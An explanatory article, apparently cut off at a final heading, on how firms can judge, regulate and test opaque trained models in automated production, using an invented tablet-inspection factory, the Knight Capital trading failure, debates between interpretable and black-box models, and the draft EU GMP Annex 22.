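# Opaque AI in automated production: finding out what a process is doing, why it failed and who answers for it

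## Traceable machines and trained models

Automated production is the making, checking or handling of goods and services by machines that run without a person directing each step. Examples include filling machines, conveyor controllers and the software that routes share orders. For most of its history, the programs followed rules that engineers wrote, and when a program produced a bad result, a competent person could usually follow it back, step by step, to a cause that made sense. A process that allows this is *traceable*. Firms now also use *trained models* for many of these jobs. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called *weights*, that a computer has adjusted on data. Engineers can run, record and test a trained model and still be unable to say what rule took it from its input to its output.

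People often call such a model a *black box*, meaning a system they know only by its inputs and outputs. A more exact term is *opacity*, the condition in which a given person cannot find out how a system turns inputs into outputs. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system. A bank's credit model, for example, may be opaque to an applicant even though the bank could find out how it reached its decision. Müller also quotes an older definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, which makes opacity depend on time as well. Under that definition, a process is opaque to somebody at a given moment if they do not then know everything about it that bears on what they can conclude from it.

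### One tablet, inspected two ways

An invented tablet factory, with illustrative figures, shows the difference between traceable machines and trained models. It makes 100,000 tablets a day, of which 0.5%, or 500, are defective. Four of its steps are automated. A rule-based controller sets the fill weight, the amount of powder in each tablet. A neural network inspects the tablets by camera. An *agent*, a language model that acts in several steps by using tools such as files and databases, drafts the deviation reports, which record departures from the factory's approved procedure. A tool from an outside vendor scores the workers. On a typical day, the neural network catches 98% of the defective tablets and misses the other ten. It also wrongly rejects 1% of the good tablets, or 995.

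Suppose first that the factory had no neural network and an engineer had written the inspection step by hand. The camera takes a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, each a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The program counts the pixels below 90 and rejects the tablet if there are more than 120 of them. The technician opens the log and finds the line "dark area 131, limit 120". She opens the picture and sees that the dark pixels lie along the groove for snapping the tablet in half. One of the lamps has dimmed, leaving the groove in shadow. She changes the lamp and puts the tablet through again, and it passes.

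She now knows why the tablet failed and that it would have passed with eleven fewer dark pixels. Because the same line of code handles every tablet, she also knows which others were at risk that morning.

Now put the network back. It takes in the same 40,000 numbers. It consists of simple units called neurons, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function that works roughly as a threshold. A first layer of 100 neurons, each connected to every pixel, needs 4 million weights. One last neuron combines the 100 results into a score between 0 and 1, and the program rejects anything above 0.5. (A real inspection network would have more layers and a thriftier arrangement of connections, neither of which makes it easier to read.)

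The clean tablet scored 0.83, which is over the limit, as the earlier measurement was. That measurement was of a dark area the technician could look at, but the 0.83 corresponds to nothing she can point to on the tablet. The model computed it using 4 million numbers such as 0.0137 and −0.2210, none of which has a comment explaining it.

Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that a neural network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since every weight is open to inspection, but that it lacks a reading of those weights in terms of the thing the network is about. She could do the first layer's multiplications herself in about 46 days, at one per second without sleep, but she would have 4 million correct products and still no rule. The philosopher Creel makes this point in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* against definitions of transparency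 that rest on stepping through a calculation. Someone with the input and the weights could trace each neuron's response and predict the final classification, but still not know why the network classified the image as it did or how much each neuron contributed. Following one tablet's image through to its classification also wouldn't show her how the network treats other tablets, and the first layer alone would take another 46 days for the next one.

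Physicists face a similar problem with discarded data. Creel describes plans to use deep learning to sort particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The detectors keep about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur every second. Some of the physicists wanted a more transparent procedure because nobody could reconstruct why the new one had kept one collision and discarded another.

### Where the weights come from

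No one typed in those 4 million numbers. The factory's engineers collected, say, 50,000 pictures of tablets, and inspectors labelled each picture 0 for good or 1 for defective. The weights started out as random draws. A training program then fed the network one picture at a time and compared the score with the label by means of a *loss function*, a formula that turns the size of a mistake into a number. A common choice is the squared difference: if a good tablet (label 0) scores 0.7, the loss is (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49. For each weight the program works out how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a little the other way:

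$$w_i^{\text{new}} = w_i^{\text{old}} - \epsilon \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, $w_i$ is one weight, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate, a small number the engineers pick. If the loss would rise by 0.2 per unit increase in some weight, and the learning rate is 0.01, that weight drops by 0.002. The program adjusts all the other weights in the same step, then goes on to the next picture. After training, the engineers test the network on pictures they had held back. If it does well, they freeze the weights and install the network on the line.

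Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out a loop in this procedure. The size of each weight's step depends on the current values of all the other weights, and each step changes the values that the next steps depend on. The history of a single weight therefore makes little sense on its own.

It also explains how the training record can be complete while the rule stays unknown. One pass through the pictures makes 200 billion small adjustments (4 million weights times 50,000 pictures), and with enough storage an engineer could log all of them. The log would show exactly how a given weight came to be 0.0137, but it would contain no statement about tablets, because the training program only compared scores with labels. People defined defects only by labelling examples, and nothing in the loss function favours weights that a person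 could read. Researchers can examine the weights after training, with partial results, but training itself does not produce a readable rule.

### The same answer every time

A frozen network will give the same picture the same score every time, such as 0.83, apart from rounding differences between processors. An auditor who sees that score repeated a thousand times learns that the network is stable, but still doesn't know what about the picture produced the score. Repeatability can be mistaken for understanding, especially in a validation file.

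(The repeatability belongs to the picture, too, and not to the tablet. Put the same tablet back under the camera at a slightly different angle and thousands of pixel values change. The score may well land on the other side of 0.5.)

An error can also be traceable without being repeatable. Creel describes telescopes hung from high-altitude balloons, where cosmic rays strike the electronics and flip stored bits. Engineers cannot repeat such an error, because they cannot make the same ray strike the same circuit again. Someone who knows the hardware and the state of the stored data can still trace the bad reading to the flipped bit.

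Repeatability is still useful because it makes *replay* possible, which means running a recorded case again under the same conditions or with one thing changed. The technician could lighten the groove in the stored picture, run it again and see whether the score falls. She would then know something about how the network responds to that picture, though she would not yet have the rule.

### Opaque for what reason, and in what respect

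People at a factory may complain that a system is a black box for different reasons. In a 2016 article on machine learning, Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over many dimensions and the way people reason.

The tool that scores workers may be opaque only because it is secret. Its vendor could be selling a short table of points and declining to show it. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) mentions a real case, COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend. It is closed to people without proprietary access, though its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. The fill-weight controller is opaque to a line operator who does not read code, but clear to an engineer who does. The inspection network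 is the case of mismatch. Neither publishing its weights nor teaching the technician to program would help, since the people who trained it are in the same position as the technician. Only a contract or a law will deal with secrecy, and only training or a translator will help someone who cannot read code. There is dispute over whether mismatch is unavoidable or something a firm brings on itself by choosing that kind of model, and the answer affects who should take the blame when the model fails.

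Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency by what a person would know about a system, whereas Burrell's division concerns why they cannot see into it. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which the program turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others.

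The hand-written inspection step shows why that independence matters. Its algorithm is a single sentence, but the technician could not have found the dim lamp by reading that sentence or the code. She needed information about the run, namely the picture from that morning. A fault could also have been in the structure. If the ready-made function that counts dark pixels silently skipped the edge of the frame, the engineer's own code would look correct and still miss chipped edges.

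For the network, the pattern is nearly the reverse. Run transparency is easy to achieve, since it only requires keeping the picture, the version of the weights and the name of the machine. Functional transparency involves two algorithms. The one that did the learning is the update rule above, which is well known, but nobody knows the algorithm it produced. The sources differ slightly on structural transparency. Creel grants that for smaller networks, where every response is traceable, there is a sense in which one knows how the code carries out the algorithm. Duede, applying the same scheme, says that networks lack structural transparency because it is not clear how the weights carry out whatever the network has learned. Duede seems to be right by Creel's own standard, which requires understanding how the code brings about the result, not just being able to read it. Either way, a vendor who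 is asked what rule the network follows cannot answer by handing over a complete run log.

### Why this network and not another

Suppose that, with some luck, the technician establishes that shadowed grooves raise the score. She then knows roughly why the network rejected her tablet, but not why training on those 50,000 pictures produced a network that reacts to shadowed grooves. Perhaps too few of the good tablets in the pictures had them. The order of the pictures or the random starting weights may also have played a part.

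Stein and Raidl call ignorance about the trained network's outputs *prediction opacity* and ignorance about the process that produced it *learning opacity*. Learning opacity affects even people who have the data, settings and source code. Together these describe the training process completely, but the people who have them often cannot say even roughly what a change to any of them will do until they run the training. Stein and Raidl cite several experiments that show this. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio found that changing only the range from which the starting weights were drawn shifted the error on test data by up to 12%. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network failed to train at all from one set of starting conditions but trained properly from another. In 2017, Koh and Liang showed that an imperceptible change to a single training image could flip the trained network's output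 on 16 of 30 test images.

That last result shows that looking through the training pictures is not a reliable way to predict what they will produce. But it came from a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show how often an accidental speck of dust in one training picture would have a similar effect. Stein and Raidl go further and suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because the sensitivity that causes it also lets a network learn. The experiments do not settle whether this is true.

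The difference matters when the factory makes a repair. Changing the lamp left the rest of the hand-written step unchanged. If the engineers add 2,000 pictures of shadowed grooves and retrain the model, they get a new set of 4 million weights, and the model may then classify some unrelated tablets differently.

### A conventional failure, traced

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million after a software error on 1 August 2012. The error involved no trained model, and the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), worked out what had happened. Its findings are in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

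The chain began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it on its servers. Power Peg was part of Knight's order router, a program that took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges to fill them. The function relied on a counter that added up the shares already traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was full, but this did no harm as long as nothing called the function.

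In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician mistakenly copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

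On the morning of 1 August, orders carrying the flag arrived. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending out child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold by mistake. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

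A person can understand every step in this account and could have changed it. The SEC names several things Knight could have done: check the installation a second time, retest in 2005, and heed the 97 automatic e-mails that its staff received before the market opened, which cited the error "Power Peg disabled". No comparable list exists for the clean tablet that scored 0.83.

The same events also show the limits of traceability. While the orders were going out, Knight's staff could not find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well. Humphreys defines opacity relative to a time, so by his definition the router was opaque to Knight's engineers during the 45 minutes it was sending the orders.

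### Old software can be opaque too

Knight's engineers are not the only people to have lost track of what was in their own program. Creel discusses climate models, which grow over years as scientists add parts for oceans, ice or clouds and then adjust the whole until it runs again. Many of the adjustments are *kludges*, local fixes that work but that nobody has a principled reason for. A model with enough of these may appear to follow a tidy algorithm while actually following a messier one that nobody has written down. Smaller errors can go unnoticed too. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation through two standard software packages, both written entirely by people, and found coding errors that came to light only when the results were compared.

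The factory's fill-weight controller could end up like this. After fifteen years it might contain an instruction, written by an engineer who has since retired, to add 0.4 milligrams whenever the batch number begins with a 7. Trained models also lose traceability gradually, since a very small network is perfectly readable. Creel's example is the perceptron of 1958, which adds up its weighted inputs and returns one if the sum passes a threshold. With two inputs, say dark area and diameter, it is effectively a written rule.

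The two kinds of machine therefore differ partly in degree, and a buyer who assumes that conventional software is traceable because a person wrote it may be wrong. Some difference remains, though. The retired engineer had a reason for the 0.4 milligrams, perhaps a damp batch of powder in 2014, and a colleague could telephone him or remove the line of code and see what breaks. Creel regards the opacity of large simulations as an accident of their size and the gradual build-up of code, and a smaller program of the same kind would be easier to follow. No one ever had a reason for the weight of 0.0137, so there is nobody to ask about it.

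## Deciding whether an opaque model may do the job

A firm that cannot learn a network's rule can still decide how much should depend on the network. It will decide badly if it decides once for "AI" as a whole, because one production line can contain a readable rule, a neural network and a language model a few metres apart. It does better to divide the process into steps, each with an output that somebody could in principle call right or wrong, and to ask four questions about each:

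1. Can someone check the output independently and cheaply?
2. How bad is an error that nobody notices, and can the firm undo it?
3. Does an *interpretable model*, one simple enough for a person to read its rule directly, do the job about as well?
4. Will the firm owe somebody reasons for the output?

The firm shouldn't add the answers up into a score. If an interpretable model does about as well, the firm loses little by using it and needn't consider an opaque one. If the interpretable model does clearly worse, an opaque model is defensible where its outputs are easy to check or its errors are mild. If its outputs are hard to check and its errors are serious, the firm needs strong test evidence before relying on it. Owing a person reasons for a decision nearly rules out an opaque model, because a good average record doesn't explain that person's result.

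For the invented tablet factory, the answers come out roughly like this:

| Step | Cheap independent check? | An unnoticed error | Interpretable alternative | Reasons owed to a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-weight controller | Yes, with a scale | Wrong doses; the factory can still hold the batch | Already in use | No |
| Camera inspection | For rejected tablets only | A defective tablet reaches a patient | A hand-written rule, probably worse | No |
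| Agent drafting deviation reports | For single facts, not for omissions | The real fault stays in the process | A fixed form, for part of the work | Rarely, though inspectors will question the report |
| Tool scoring workers | No | Lost pay or a lost job | Probably a table of points | Yes |

Engineers can read the controller's rule, and a scale catches its mistakes, so the factory would gain nothing by replacing it with a network.

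The inspection network is a harder case. It rejects 1,485 tablets a day, of which 490 are defective. At five seconds a tablet, a person could recheck all the rejects in about two hours and recover the good ones, whose loss costs the factory money. The network also passes 98,515 tablets a day, ten of them defective. Finding those ten before they reach patients would take a person about 137 hours.

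Suppose the engineers try the hand-written rule on the same test pictures and it catches 90% of defects. The factory would then miss 50 defective tablets a day with the rule, compared with ten with the network. A readable rule may be worth using if the extra forty tablets only have harmless specks. But if they have cracked coatings that release a slow-release dose all at once, the factory should use the network, provided that good tests support its 98% detection rate.

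What the firm connects the model to partly determines whether anyone can undo an error. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an opaque recognition system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard reviews the footage before anyone acts, the guard can catch the mistake. If the system is part of a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets, people may be unable to stop the same mistake. The factory faces a milder version of this choice when it decides whether to send rejected tablets to a bin, where somebody can check them again, or to a grinder.

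A reviewer who reads the agent's reports one at a time can miss an error that shows only across many of them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk class for each. The quality team approved the classifications one by one. Months later, a review by site showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site medium or low. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, while this one did packaging, and it gave a low score when it didn't find words such as "sterile". Some of those deviations should have counted as high risk, but each classification had looked plausible by itself.

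One remedy is to divide the step further. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, separates two tasks: retrieving and summarising earlier deviations that may be related to a new one, and naming the new deviation's probable root cause. Both tasks can use the same model and records, but the second needs far more evidence to support it. The factory could let the agent retrieve and summarise the earlier deviations and leave the diagnosis to an engineer.

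The tool that scores workers does badly on every question. The factory has no independent measure of what a worker's score should have been, a dismissal is hard to reverse, and the worker can fairly ask why. The vendor's secrecy makes matters worse. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic ones, but the factory can't tell which of these the tool is until the vendor discloses it. The factory should insist on that disclosure before signing the contract.

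Disclosure wouldn't make the tool fair, though. Rystrøm and colleagues give the example of a readable rule that refuses benefits to anyone unemployed for more than six months, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

### The case for models people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks firms give up on interpretable models much too early. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. She adds that interpretable models often do perform as well when the data are tables with meaningful columns.

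Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict reoffending. An algorithm trained on records from Broward County, Florida, produced three rules that predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for anyone else. The rules are about as accurate as COMPAS on those records, and a defendant could check the prediction against their own file and spot a wrong entry in it.

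Rudin argues that such a simple rival is likely to exist because a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large, varied set of models probably includes some that a person can read. This argument is stronger for some problems than others. Rearrest depends heavily on things that aren't in the file, so many models end up equally mediocre at predicting it. But a crack in a tablet shows in the picture, so a better model can keep gaining accuracy by detecting it.

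Readable models can also expose mistakes that ordinary tests miss. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients because a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced a rule that asthma *lowers* the risk of death. Hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did well, so the pattern in the records was real. A hospital that used such a model to choose whom to send home would have sent home patients with asthma who needed intensive care. Testing the model on held-back records from the same hospitals would not have caught the mistake, because those records contained the same pattern.

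Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more computation and expert time to build. She also makes a weaker proposal, that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. A buyer could write this requirement into any contract.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

The answer varies with the kind of data, and for tables, recent evidence mostly supports Rudin. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of generalised additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. A generalised additive model draws one curve for each input, showing how much that input adds to or takes from the prediction, and sums the results. A person can look at every curve. The study found no strict trade-off between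 accuracy and interpretability.

Opaque models for tables have improved as well. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model*, trained a large neural network on artificial tables so that it could make predictions from a new table without the usual training. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows it beat the earlier methods they tested by a wide margin. A factory's personnel records would be about that size. Rudin's claim is therefore a good first guess for tables, but the firm has to run the comparison on its own data. (For the worker scores the comparison settles less than usual, since the factory owes reasons whichever model wins.)

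A rule about individual pixels would mean nothing to anyone, so for images researchers have tried to build readable parts into neural networks. *This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chen, Li and colleagues including Rudin, describes a network that compares patches of a new picture with patches stored from its training pictures and adds up the similarities. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without the readable part.

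That is a small loss when identifying birds, but 3.5 points off the factory's 98% would raise its daily misses from ten to more than 27. The network is also only partly readable. A technician could see that it matched a mark on her tablet to a stored picture of a crack, but ordinary opaque layers decide what counts as similar. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) found that artefacts of JPEG compression, a common way of shrinking image files, could distort the matching. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds Look Like Cars*, manipulated the stored examples in such networks and warned that the visual matches can give users a false sense of security. These networks are easier to examine than plain ones, but still much harder to examine than the hand-written rule.

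For text, the answer depends on whether the job is to sort documents or to write them. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) made a language model score each text on a set of named concepts, then classified the text from those scores. Their models were competitive with black-box classifiers and sometimes better. Here too an opaque model produces the scores, so a person can see how the concepts lead to the classification but not how the words lead to the concepts. A short decision tree or points table can't draft a deviation report, so the factory's readable alternative for writing is to require less prose and use a form with fixed fields.

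### Reliability without an explanation

If no readable model is good enough, the firm has to decide whether good results alone can justify using an opaque one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that they can. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors were justified in using both drugs because they had evidence that they worked.

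London adds that explanations in medicine have often been wrong, so a plausible mechanism is weaker support than a careful trial. But he would confine a model to the specific tasks for which someone has shown it to be accurate and reliable. That restriction would rule out using the pneumonia model to decide who needs care, because researchers had tested it on a different task, predicting deaths under the care that patients were then receiving.

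In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend *computational reliabilism*, the view that a person is justified in trusting an algorithm's result if the process behind it usually gives correct results. They look for evidence of this reliability in checks on the program and its results, tests of whether the results hold up under changed assumptions, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert judgement. They doubt that transparency settles whether to trust an algorithm, since people also need grounds to trust whatever makes it transparent. They add that even when trust in a result is justified, acting on it can be morally wrong.

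The comparison with medicines has two weaknesses. First, aspirin is the same molecule in every pharmacy, but a network's results depend on the camera images it receives, and a dim lamp can take it outside the conditions it was tested under. The factory would have to keep showing that those conditions still hold. Second, patients in 1950 had no equally effective drug that was fully understood. When a firm does have an equally good readable model, the example of aspirin gives it no reason to prefer the opaque one.

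Rudin and London disagree less than their titles suggest. Rudin's strict rule applies where a readable model performs as well as the opaque one, and London's argument is most persuasive where none does. The remaining dispute is over how often such a readable model exists and how hard a firm must look before it may say it hasn't found one. The pneumonia case is a reason to look hard, since the people testing a model may not know which task they have actually tested.

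Wood and Rebera argue that people of good character and judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they know enough about what the systems do. This is plausible for an officer who can look at a scene and see that something is wrong. It helps much less with 98,515 passed tablets that nobody looks at individually.

### Whether critics ask more of machines than of people

People's reasoning is hidden too. An inspector who rejects a tablet can say that it looked chipped, but she can't report what her visual system did, and people's accounts of their own motives are often wrong. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that many demands for transparent algorithms therefore set a double standard. People accept a judge's explanation of a sentencing decision in terms of her beliefs and aims, without asking what her neurons were doing.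 Zerilli and colleagues would require explanations of algorithms at the same level, and they see little justification for demanding more.

In *Validating Artificial Intelligence with Probabilistic Output in a Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) Environment*, Klimas applies the argument to medicines factories. Human inspectors miss defects, and the same inspector can give different verdicts on the same item. The industry handles this with the Knapp method, in which inspectors examine a prepared set of containers repeatedly to measure how often they reject each one. A machine may take over if it does at least as well. Klimas asks why other AI models with variable results shouldn't qualify in the same way.

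In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), Jocelyn Maclure objects that the general argument compares one brain with one network and leaves out the institutions around the brain. A judge has to publish reasons that other people can attack, a higher court can overturn her rulings, and colleagues and procedures make up for some of what she can't see in herself. A firm that replaces a person with an opaque model may lose all such checks, even if the model is no more opaque than the person. In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people.

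Klimas also grants that an AI model's unexpected behaviour can be more abrupt and more systemic than a person's. Six inspectors have different blind spots, so one may catch a chip that another would overlook. If the network has a blind spot for chips along the groove, it affects every tablet on every shift, and adding a second copy of the network won't help.

These replies matter more for some steps than for others. The inspection network judges tablets, which are not owed a hearing, so it is fair to compare its error rates with those of human inspectors, allowing for errors that repeat. A worker who loses pay over a score can question a human manager and appeal to someone above that manager, and Maclure's reply applies fully to her.

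### A regulator's answer

Medicines regulators have had to turn these arguments into a rule. The European Union's requirements for making medicines, known as good manufacturing practice (GMP), already include an annex on computerised systems. In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international body of inspectorates, published a draft of another annex for consultation.

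PIC/S's *Annex 22* applies to trained models in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers only models that are both static (they do not change during use) and deterministic (identical inputs give identical outputs). Models that keep learning during use, models whose outputs can vary for the same input, and generative AI, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical applications, a firm may use generative AI if qualified staff are responsible for checking that the outputs are suitable.

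A frozen model that always gives the same output for the same input is valuable to an inspector because earlier test results still apply to it. Drapeau describes validation, the formal demonstration that a system does its job, as a claim that the system running tomorrow is close enough to the one the firm tested yesterday for the test results to count. That claim is harder to support if the weights change overnight, or if the same picture can pass at nine and fail at ten. London could accept this reasoning because it preserves evidence of reliability.

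The draft's scope rule sorts models by whether they stay the same, so a firm can satisfy it without knowing why its model rejects anything. The factory's network falls within the permitted class because it is frozen and gives the same score for the same input, though nobody can read its rule. Suppose another trained model consisted of just two numbers, a limit on dark area and a limit on diameter, and a program refitted them every night from the day's results. A technician could read that model aloud, but the draft would keep it out of critical use because it learns.

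The drafters did address understanding in another clause. Under it, a firm testing a model for a critical use should record which features of the input contributed to a decision, and reviewers should consider whether those features are relevant before they approve the results. The clause's usefulness depends on the methods for finding those features, and their accuracy is disputed.

Lack of repeatability is also a weak reason to exclude language models. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab changed some of the low-level arithmetic in the software that runs a language model, then sent the model the same prompt 1,000 times and got 1,000 identical answers. A firm could do the same with its own copy of a model, but the model's mistakes would still be hard to anticipate.

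Drapeau gives better reasons for caution, and they apply even when the model's output doesn't vary. A firm that buys a language model usually can't show that its test cases were absent from the training text. The model's account of its reasoning may not match what it computed, and a high probability for a word doesn't make the sentence true. The vendor can also change the model without the firm noticing.

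The draft allows the factory's inspection network if it meets the test requirements, and leaves the hand-coded controller to the older annex. It won't help with the factory's worst case, the tool that scores workers, which probably falls outside its scope because the drafters were concerned with medicines and their records. How the draft treats the agent depends on whether a draft deviation report has a "direct impact" on data integrity.

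The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) raised that uncertainty among the objections it submitted on 7 October, the last day of the consultation. ISPE pointed out that the draft doesn't define "direct impact", and warned that firms might classify too many uses as critical out of caution. It also objected to dividing uses into critical and non-critical, since existing international guidance on medicines sorts models into three levels of impact. It mainly asked the regulators to drop the exclusions and let firms use learning, variable and generative models in critical work when they can justify doing so on the basis of science and risk.

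The agent's case shows that ISPE is right about the missing definition. ISPE's argument for admitting generative models is weaker. It recommends judging them partly by relevance and coherence, but every output from the tool Bhandari's client used looked coherent to the people approving it.

### Where the draft stands

The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments by February 2026, when the European Medicines Agency expected the final annex to be published by the end of the year (EMA, 2026). At a meeting that month, trade associations asked for language models to be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework, and the regulators replied that they had no position yet. In April, Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* that the review of comments was complete and that one of the main themes was opposition to banning technologies by category.

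Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's working group of inspectors, said in a May 2026 interview in Cell & Gene (*What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*) that the drafters were considering a change. They might judge a model by its impact on patients and products, and by how far a firm can reduce the risk, rather than by whether it is deterministic or probabilistic. That would bring the annex closer to the first two of the four questions.

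EMA held a two-day workshop on the idea. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists people from three industry bodies to lead all six topics at the open session on 30 June, so the prepared answers came from the side that wanted the exclusions relaxed. EMA wrote the questions, and some were sceptical. Its *Good manufacturing practice* workshop page shows that it asked how reliably guardrails, the filters and checks a firm puts around a model, can catch invented data, and whether some critical decisions should stay closed to such models whatever the safeguards. The drafting group reviewed the contributions in private on 1 July.

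The workshop hasn't yet changed the published text. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a meeting on 16 June list publication for early 2027, and Drapeau reported in August that the inspectors' working group planned to give the Commission a final version in the last quarter of 2026. On 4 November Bhandari still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft whose wording might change. The factory can go ahead with its inspection network under either approach, if the tests support it. Building the agent into any critical step before the final text appears would be unwise.

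## Testing and monitoring a model by its outputs

Because nobody can read the inspection network's rule, the factory has to accept or reject the network based on its results. A test only supports conclusions about tablets like the ones tested, so the factory has to plan which tablets to include. The draft Annex 22, which allows a frozen model like this one if it passes its tests, sets out that planning in a sensible order. Most of its clauses would also suit a firm that makes car parts or sorts invoices.

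### What the network is for

PIC/S asks for a detailed description of the intended use before testing starts. It has to cover the data the model will take in, including all common and rare variations, and an expert in the process has to take responsibility for the description. The factory's description would have to be more specific than "finds defective tablets". It would list the tablet strengths and colours, the camera and lamps, the belt speed, the kinds of defect, and known sources of trouble such as a shadowed groove.

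A vague description of a hand-written rule is tolerable because an engineer can work out from the code what the rule will do with a blue tablet. To find out what the network will do, someone has to put blue tablets under the camera and count the results.

The draft then has the firm divide this range of inputs into subgroups, for example by site, equipment, or type and severity of defect. An overall average can hide a complete failure in one subgroup. Suppose ten of the 500 defective tablets a day have cracked coatings, the most dangerous defect on the line. A network that missed all ten and caught every other defective tablet would have the same 2% miss rate as the factory's network.

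### How good it has to be

The factory next chooses its measures and the values the network must reach. A day's results look like this:

| | Network rejects | Network passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective tablets | 490 | 10 | 500 |
| Good tablets | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,485 | 98,515 | 100,000 |

The *miss rate* is the share of defective tablets that the network passes, here 10 out of 500, or 2%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of good tablets that it rejects, here 995 out of 99,500, or 1%. Although both rates are low, only 490 of the 1,485 rejects, about a third, are defective. Good tablets outnumber defective ones by 199 to 1, so rejecting even 1% of them produces more rejects than catching 98% of the defective ones.

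Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a bad measure here. The network gets 98,995 verdicts right, so its accuracy is 99.0%. A model that passed every tablet regardless of the picture would have an accuracy of 99.5%.

PIC/S nevertheless lists accuracy among its examples of suitable measures, along with precision (the share of rejects that are defective) and the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of defects caught. Precision and F1 also depend on the share of tablets that are defective. This network has an F1 score of 0.49 on the production line and 0.98 on a test set that is half defective, so a vendor could truthfully quote a score that the factory wouldn't get in production. The factory should base its criteria on the miss rate and the false-reject rate, because they don't change with the share of defective tablets.

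The draft requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The firm therefore needs a measured baseline of how well people do the job today, as Bhandari points out in Pharmaceutical Online, but many firms won't have one.

Even with a baseline, it may be unclear whether the network is better than the inspectors. Suppose the factory's inspectors catch 96% of defects and wrongly reject 0.4% of good tablets. The network catches more defects but throws away about 600 more good tablets a day, and the draft includes no method for weighing one against the other. The factory could reasonably accept the extra rejects as a cost but refuse any drop in detection. It should check detection separately for each type of defect, since inspectors who catch 96% of all defects may well catch every cracked coating.

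### How many defective tablets the test needs

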